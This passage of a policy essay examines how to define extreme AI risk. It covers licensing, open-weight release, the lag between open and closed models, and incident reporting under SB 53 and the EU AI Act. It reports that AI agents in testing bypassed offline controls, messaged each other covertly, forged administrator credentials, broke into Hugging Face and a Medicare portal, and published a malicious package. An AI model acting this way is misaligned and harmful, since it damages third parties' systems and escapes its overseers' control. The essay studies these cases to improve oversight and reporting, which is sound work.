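Liability also becomes less useful as the harm grows. If a court awarded $10 million for each of 50,000 deaths, the bill would be $500 billion, which very few companies could pay. After extinction there would be nobody to sue. This is a good reason to require approval in advance, as a licence does, for models that could cause the worst harms.

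Licensing also has problems. Seger and colleagues warned that regulation is costly to comply with, that the industry may gain too much influence over its regulators, and that companies might use safety as an excuse to hold back competitors. A licence that applies only to release would also not reduce the risk of a model escaping during testing. For that, a regulator would have to approve the model's training or its use inside the company.

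Halting development would prevent all four disasters, but it would also give up the model's benefits. Someone who accepts the one-in-a-million figure should favour a halt unless the model would save more than about 8,000 lives a year, as a model that helped cure a common disease might. The halt would also have to cover other developers, or one of them would probably build a similar model.

American licensing rules can't stop Chinese companies, which make many of the leading open models, from publishing them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but The Next Web reports that it doesn't yet cover open ones. A developer can therefore face more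 scrutiny for a closed model than for an open one, even though it can't withdraw an open model after release.

### How developers have decided

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it fine-tuned versions of the model to be as good as possible at creating biological threats and at hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Even these versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" capability threshold in both areas. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model.

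OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that an internal advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that the modified model had not reached High. Seger and colleagues had recommended testing models in their most dangerous form, as OpenAI did. This is much more informative than testing the version that a developer publishes.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm determined what the tests could show. Reaching the High threshold is a sign that a model could contribute to thousands of deaths, so a result below it is better evidence about an attack that would kill 50,000 people than about one that would kill 200. A model below High could still help someone poison a crowded station. To rule out catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, a developer would need tests designed for smaller attacks.

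*Our Approach to Frontier AI*, which introduced Meta's framework in 2025, says that the company also looks for particular catastrophic outcomes, involving cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, then sets thresholds by how much a model would help cause them. Meta takes the benefits into account too, and in the announcement it strongly favours open release, describing it as essential to American leadership in technology. Loss of control isn't among the areas the announcement names, so a Meta analyst who followed it closely could leave extinction caused by an escaped model out of the assessment.

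Meta's practice has varied. The Centre for Future Generations criticised the company for publishing the weights of Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own framework, although the framework doesn't commit Meta to publishing one. Meta did publish an assessment for its later Code World Model. It launched Muse Spark in April 2026, and a table by Epoch AI lists that model as available only through an API. The table doesn't include a reason, and the decision may have been commercial.

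The Chinese developer Z.ai came closest to following the words "at least initially". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai used the delay to evaluate the model's safety with vetted security partners, then published the weights under a permissive licence. OpenAI and Anthropic took a more lasting approach by requiring organisations to register before using the models most capable of such attacks.

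Two weeks is enough time to find some serious problems and warn a few important software companies, but not enough for most organisations to improve their defences. The Firefox test, which Epoch AI reported about two months after the release, involved this same model. In the invented example, a two-week delay would reduce the expected deaths from the attack that kills 50,000 by less than one.

### What a lag of months means for "at least initially"

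A developer that withholds a dangerous model can use open models' lag behind closed ones to estimate how long the benefit will last. Researchers have measured this lag in several ways.

In July 2026, AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared open and closed models' performance in cyberattacks. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

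Epoch AI combined many benchmarks into one index of general ability. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model wasn't clearly better, meaning that any lead it had could be due to chance. The average lag between the two dates was four months. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months.

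| Estimate | What it measured | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, for most of 2025 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability since 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability in 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates don't show a clear trend. AISI's figures fell, while Epoch's estimate for general ability rose slightly. The two organisations' figures for cyberattacks come from different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the lag has grown since July.

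The true lag may be longer than some of these estimates suggest. Epoch noted that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers focus on raising their scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, and Epoch can't include a model that lacks enough public results.

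A lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyberattacks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a later open model, Kimi K3, did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American models in a joint British and American evaluation. AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

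When open models do catch up, they may be cheaper to use. AISI estimated that one long attempt on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for comparable closed models. The open models' safeguards did little to stop the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but it usually complied when asked again.

Suppose the developer in the example keeps its model private and a rival publishes an equally capable one six months later. The delay avoids half a year of added harm, which is about 11 expected deaths from the two attacks and $40 million from the outage. Unless someone has used the time to prepare, the risk then rises to the same level as if the developer had published at once.

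Suppose that defenders use the six months to halve the harm that open weights add through the attack that kills 50,000. This prevents another 10 expected deaths in every later year. After three years, the preparation has prevented 30 expected deaths, compared with about 10 from delaying that attack. Most of the value of withholding a model for a few months therefore comes from what other people do in the meantime, and much of that value is lost if the developer tells nobody what the model can do.

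How much defenders can do depends on the threat. A software company may be able to fix a flaw in days, but its customers may take months to install the fix. Fixing flaws also takes skilled people. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, mentions a report that security responders were under strain after a wave of serious flaws became known in October 2026, though he thought this looked like a sign that the system was working.

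Biological defences probably take longer to put in place. Guerra's team recommends controlling access to dangerous information, screening orders for DNA and RNA, detecting misuse early and responding quickly to attacks. Persuading every supplier to screen its orders could take years. AISI also said that its cyber results support no conclusions about other abilities, so the lag in biology may differ from the lag in hacking.

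The lag is a partial answer to the objection that rivals will publish anyway. It exists because the companies with the best models have mostly kept them closed. If they published each model on the day it was ready, defenders would have no warning. But a single company can't extend the lag by withholding its model, because it doesn't control when someone else will match it. Only an agreement or rule that covers the leading open developers could extend it.

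Seger and colleagues tied the phrase "at least initially" to progress in society's defences and in safety techniques, not to a number of months. A developer could likewise state what has to happen before it publishes a model's weights. For a model that is good at hacking, the condition might be that the makers of the most widely used software have fixed the flaws the model found and that most users have installed the updates. If a rival publishes an equally capable model before then, the developer should reconsider, because keeping its own weights private may no longer protect many people.

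## Checking the definition against real incidents and the harms it leaves out

Drafters can test a finished definition on past events. They apply each part of it to the facts of an event, then change one fact at a time to see when the event starts or stops meeting the definition. Three cases from 2026 are suitable because the developers or victims published first-hand accounts. In each, AI systems that a developer was running internally got into other people's computers without permission.

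Seger and colleagues' wording raises two questions about each case: did it cause significant physical harm, and did it disrupt a key societal function? California's SB 53 raises another, because the "catastrophic risk" that developers must plan for is separate from the "critical safety incident" that they must report. The State of California lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
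- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

Only the item on deception can apply to an event that did no harm.

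### Three break-ins

Over a weekend in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. When it was published, Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were. It had found no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public, but was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

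OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published almost six weeks later, gives a longer list. Agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They copied private test data into a public dataset and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI (2026) had already disclosed that they also used four accounts on four other services.

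Nobody reported any physical harm. CISA's list of critical functions includes research and development, and many researchers rely on Hugging Face, but neither company reported that the site had stopped working. The event therefore doesn't meet either part of Seger and colleagues' wording.

Whether it was a critical safety incident depends on the item about deception. OpenAI's agents bypassed the controls meant to keep them offline, exchanged messages through channels they weren't allowed to use and forged administrator credentials. A lawyer for the state could call the forgery a deceptive technique, and could quote OpenAI's description of the event as a "warning shot" to argue that it revealed a higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's lawyer could reply that breaking into a system is different from deceiving the people who run it. The exception for evaluations probably wouldn't help OpenAI much,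 because the evaluation was meant to measure attacks on practice targets, not escapes from OpenAI's network.

Outsiders may never learn how OpenAI read the act. Reports of critical safety incidents are exempt from California's public records law.

In the Australian case, a few weeks earlier, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that gives researchers summary data about Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI later notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file, according to the notice quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or deleted anything. The deputy prime minister, Richard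 Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" and said that Medicare itself was not compromised, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

Nobody was hurt and Medicare kept running. The event almost certainly wasn't a critical safety incident either, because SB 53's item on deception protects only the developer's controls, and the controls the agent is known to have bypassed were the portal's. On that reading, a model can bypass any number of other people's safeguards without triggering a report, as long as it doesn't deceive its developer and does little damage.

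The third case is a group of incidents in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into fictional companies. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm, they did. They gained unauthorised access to three real organisations:

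- Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic considered this the most serious impact.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model compromised one company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

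Again, no one reported injuries or lost services. The package did deceive whoever installed it, but Anthropic saw no model try to escape the test environment or pursue a goal of its own. If that account is right, these incidents probably don't meet SB 53's item on deception. But the account is Anthropic's own, and the company was still discussing an independent review with the evaluation organisation METR when it published.

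The table gives the results, assuming that all the models count as frontier models under SB 53.

| Test | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant physical harm | No | No | No |
| Disruption to a key societal function | No | No | No |
| More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage | No | No | No |
| Critical safety incident | Arguable | Almost certainly not | Probably not |

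The first three rows seem right. A definition of extreme risk that covered the harm done in these cases would also cover many ordinary data breaches. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists several that did more damage, including a 2022 breach that exposed personal and health claims data for about 9.7 million customers of the insurer Medibank.

### Changing one fact

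A drafter can learn more from these events by changing their facts. If the Australian agent had stopped the Medicare claims payment system for a month, it would clearly have disrupted a key function. The incident might still not have been reportable in California, because SB 53 has no separate test for lost services.

If the 15 systems had belonged to hospitals, and the malicious package had shut them down and caused 60 deaths, the incident would fit SB 53's wording on autonomous cyberattacks, because the model was acting without human supervision. The death toll would also be above the threshold of 50.

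With ten deaths, the harm would be too small to count as a catastrophic risk. Anthropic would have to report it only as a loss of control that caused death, and the act doesn't define "loss of control". Anthropic described the real incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment, because the models were doing the task they had been given. A developer could use the same reasoning to argue that it never lost control. Drafters can prevent this argument by specifying that loss of control includes any case where a model acts on systems its developer did not mean it to touch, whatever the model believed.

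### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, whether because of a safeguard or luck. A definition based on outcomes can't identify near misses because they cause little or no damage.

This matters less for a definition of *risk*, which is about what might happen. An analyst can decide that nothing extreme happened at Hugging Face and still conclude that an extreme event is now more likely. But if a law uses the same severity threshold to decide what developers have to report, the regulator hears about a danger only after it has hurt people.

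OpenAI had several warnings before the July break-in. According to the company's account, on 12 May an agent first used an internal system to leave a message for other agents. In late May an internal team noticed such messages and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Agents had gained administrator access to the same system by 26 June, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage. Staff fixed flaws and rebuilt the system, but the people leading that response didn't know the significance of the messages. Testing resumed, agents were back on the internet by 8 July, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report shows that the company missed these signs and failed to act on them.

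A rule based on harm to the public would not have required OpenAI to report any of this. A rule requiring it to report unauthorised internet access within 15 days of noticing it would have made a report due by mid-June, almost a month before the break-in. The regulator might also have missed the report's importance, but OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents had done, and the team that dealt with the July outage could have read it.

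SB 53 has a more serious gap for stolen weights. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers them only if someone is killed or injured. Stealing the weights of a model that could help make a biological weapon would amount to an open-weight release, but the developer might not have to report the theft until it led to a death or injury.

Reporting rules can catch near misses if they depend on what a model or an intruder did, with no minimum amount of damage. For example, a drafter could require a report when:

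- a model reaches a network or system that its developer meant to keep it out of
- a model gains unauthorised access to somebody else's system
- a model hides its actions from monitoring
- someone copies the weights of a model above a capability threshold without permission

This list would have made all three 2026 cases reportable. It is also easier to apply than a rule about events that "could have" caused extreme harm, because a developer can check whether a model entered a system but can only guess what it might have done next.

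Australia is considering something similar. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the government's review of the incident, which recommended considering mandatory, time-bound reporting, "including but not limited to misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". An incident can fit either category without causing any damage. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November, but this one commits it only to considering such reporting.

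### Finding out, and telling others

A reporting deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident doesn't make the developer discover it sooner. The Australian break-in happened on 19 June, local time, and OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company then took another 29 days to tell Services Australia. A 15-day limit would have cut those 29 days by about half, but it wouldn't have shortened the nearly eight weeks before them. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, and the company found it in late July. The two victims it had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

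Developers should therefore be required to look for incidents as well as report them. The search can be quick. Anthropic began its review of 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day.

OpenAI's public disclosure about Hugging Face two days earlier prompted Anthropic to look. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in its own review, which it also started after the Hugging Face incident. One published report thus led to the discovery of two other sets of break-ins, which is good evidence that developers should share near misses with each other.

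California's system is poorly designed for this kind of learning. Its Office of Emergency Services receives the reports in confidence and, from 2027, will publish only anonymised, combined information once a year. The state may pass reports to the federal government and its own agencies, but the act doesn't mention foreign governments or the victims. Even if the Medicare intrusion had been reportable in California, Australia might still have learned of it from OpenAI's email to a public inbox, which staff didn't open for almost 36 hours.

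One reason to keep incident reports confidential is that a company that expects bad publicity and fines may prefer not to investigate closely. Another is that a detailed public report could help someone repeat an attack. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, Australia expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties. A regulator could also send other developers a short technical warning within days, without naming the company.

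The other difficulty is the number of reports. Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic checked led to unauthorised access, or about one in 23,500. Those runs were hacking tests, so the rate for ordinary use should be far lower. But at the test rate, a developer with a billion runs a year would have to file more than 40,000 reports, and another incident like the one at Hugging Face could easily be missed among them. A drafter could require individual reports for access to other people's systems and for stolen weights, and let developers report minor breaches of their own test environments as quarterly totals. These totals could go through an existing SB 53 channel, which requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal model use, by default every three months.

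### Harms outside the category

Even with better reporting, the definition would leave out many serious harms. Shevlane and colleagues deliberately excluded failures by incompetent models and "structural risks", which depend heavily on how an AI system interacts with larger social, political and economic forces.

They called both important but left them out for practical reasons. Their paper was about testing models, and testing one model reveals little about a risk that comes mostly from the society around the model. For incompetent models, developers already had suitable tests of accuracy and reliability. These are good reasons to limit a paper on testing but weaker reasons to limit a law. A legislator who copies the definition may also copy the exclusions without noticing that the reasons no longer apply.

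Structural risks can be large enough to count as extreme. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race to deploy AI and release unsafe systems, an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, the same as dangerous capabilities. They also estimated that five risks would still have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 even if governments and companies took practical precautions. Tests for extreme risk are meant to find two of these (dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks), but testing a single model would reveal little about the other three (environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power).

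The percentages are averages of the experts' personal beliefs, and Saeri and colleagues cautioned that they aren't measured frequencies. They also noted that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% mark. The survey supports the claim that experts take structural risks seriously better than it supports any particular percentage.

Other harms fall outside the category because they never form one large event. One example is Robodebt, an automated scheme from the same Australian agency as the Medicare portal. Between 2015 and 2019, the agency, now called Services Australia, used it to calculate welfare debts from people's averaged income, and unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. Robodebt used a crude formula rather than machine learning, but an AI system could make the same sort of mistake.

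Robodebt's total was more than US$1 billion, the financial threshold in SB 53. But it came from hundreds of thousands of separate debts over several years, and a wrong calculation isn't among the causes the act lists. Shevlane and colleagues would exclude Robodebt as incompetence, and its total was also far below their figure of hundreds of billions of dollars. Most people who received the demands would surely say that Robodebt harmed them more than OpenAI's agent did.

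Discrimination often follows the same pattern. If employers used one AI model to screen 2 million applicants from an ethnic minority each year, and 3% of them missed out on an interview because of bias, 60,000 people a year would lose a chance at a job, and few would find out why. Surveillance and declining trust are even harder to judge against a threshold. When people gradually stop attending protests because cameras can identify them, or stop believing genuine recordings because fakes are common, there is no incident to report and no date when the harm occurred. These changes might eventually add up to an accumulative existential risk, but most are worth preventing even if they never do.

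### The European Union's "systemic risk"

The EU AI Act's category of "systemic risk" can include some of these harms. The Act defines it as a risk specific to the most advanced abilities of general-purpose AI models, with a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach or from its actual or foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build with the model.

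A biased hiring model used by thousands of employers could meet that definition because it affects a fundamental right and spreads through other companies' software. It would not be an extreme risk under Seger and colleagues' definition, since rejecting job applicants causes no physical harm and disrupts no key function.

The Act's broader definition is vague. It sets no minimum number of people harmed or amount of money lost for a systemic risk, and "the society as a whole" could cover almost anything. In practice, which models the Act regulates depends mainly on how much computation was used to train them. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

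The EU's code of practice for these models narrows the task by naming four systemic risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first three closely match what SB 53 covers. Developers must also consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion over which ones they identify. A developer that identified no others would have done mostly the same work as one that looked only for extreme risks.

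The consequences of the label also differ. The developer of a systemic-risk model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, but can usually still publish the weights. If "systemic risk" were grounds for banning open release, a developer might reasonably object that keeping the weights private would not make an employer's software fairer.

### Does a severity threshold distract from present harms?

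Critics of the focus on extreme risk argue that it draws attention and money away from harms that are already happening. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", argued that talk of AI destroying humanity suits technology companies and makes it harder to regulate the harm their products do now. On this view, a company can earn a reputation for responsibility by publishing a framework about biological weapons while it continues to sell a biased product.

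A severity threshold adds to the problem because it is applied to one event at a time. The 60,000 applicants in the example above could lose their interviews every year, and the total would never meet a threshold based on deaths in a single incident. The people most exposed to such harms also tend to have the least influence over where the threshold is set. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, and gave developers and governments the most responsibility for addressing them.

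Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one part of this objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society (such as bias), or emphasised its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured how concerned participants were about different risks.

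The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones.

This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry about AI. The samples were large, and preregistration made it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards. But reading a few headlines is different from following years of news coverage. The experiments also used stories about existential risk, so they don't directly test a lower category such as extreme risk.

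They also could not measure money or officials' time, which are much more limited than worry. If a regulator assigns 15 of its 20 staff to weapons and cyberattacks, five are left for everything else, however concerned people are about discrimination. Testing that version of the objection would require comparing budgets, staffing and new laws before and after governments took up extreme risk.

Defenders of a narrow category can accept that present harms matter just as much. They argue that strict rules are acceptable only if they apply to few cases. Nearly every general-purpose model may be biased in some way, so a licence that required models to be free of bias would affect nearly all of them, and legislators would probably reject it or weaken it until it had little effect. A licence for models that could help kill tens of thousands of people would affect far fewer developers and have a better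 chance of staying strict.

They can also argue that different harms need different remedies. A court can compensate somebody who lost a job, but it can do little for the victims of a pandemic. Laws on discrimination, privacy and consumer protection apply to the employer or agency that uses a system, which is often the right target because a model's fairness can depend on how it is used.

That defence works only if the other laws exist and someone enforces them. HeadTopics reports that the agent's access in the Medicare case broke no current law, and that the Australian Federal Police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The incident was too minor to be an extreme risk, and the ordinary law meant for smaller harms didn't cover it either. A drafter who leaves a harm out of the definition should therefore check which existing law applies to it, and whether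 that law still works when an AI agent causes the harm.
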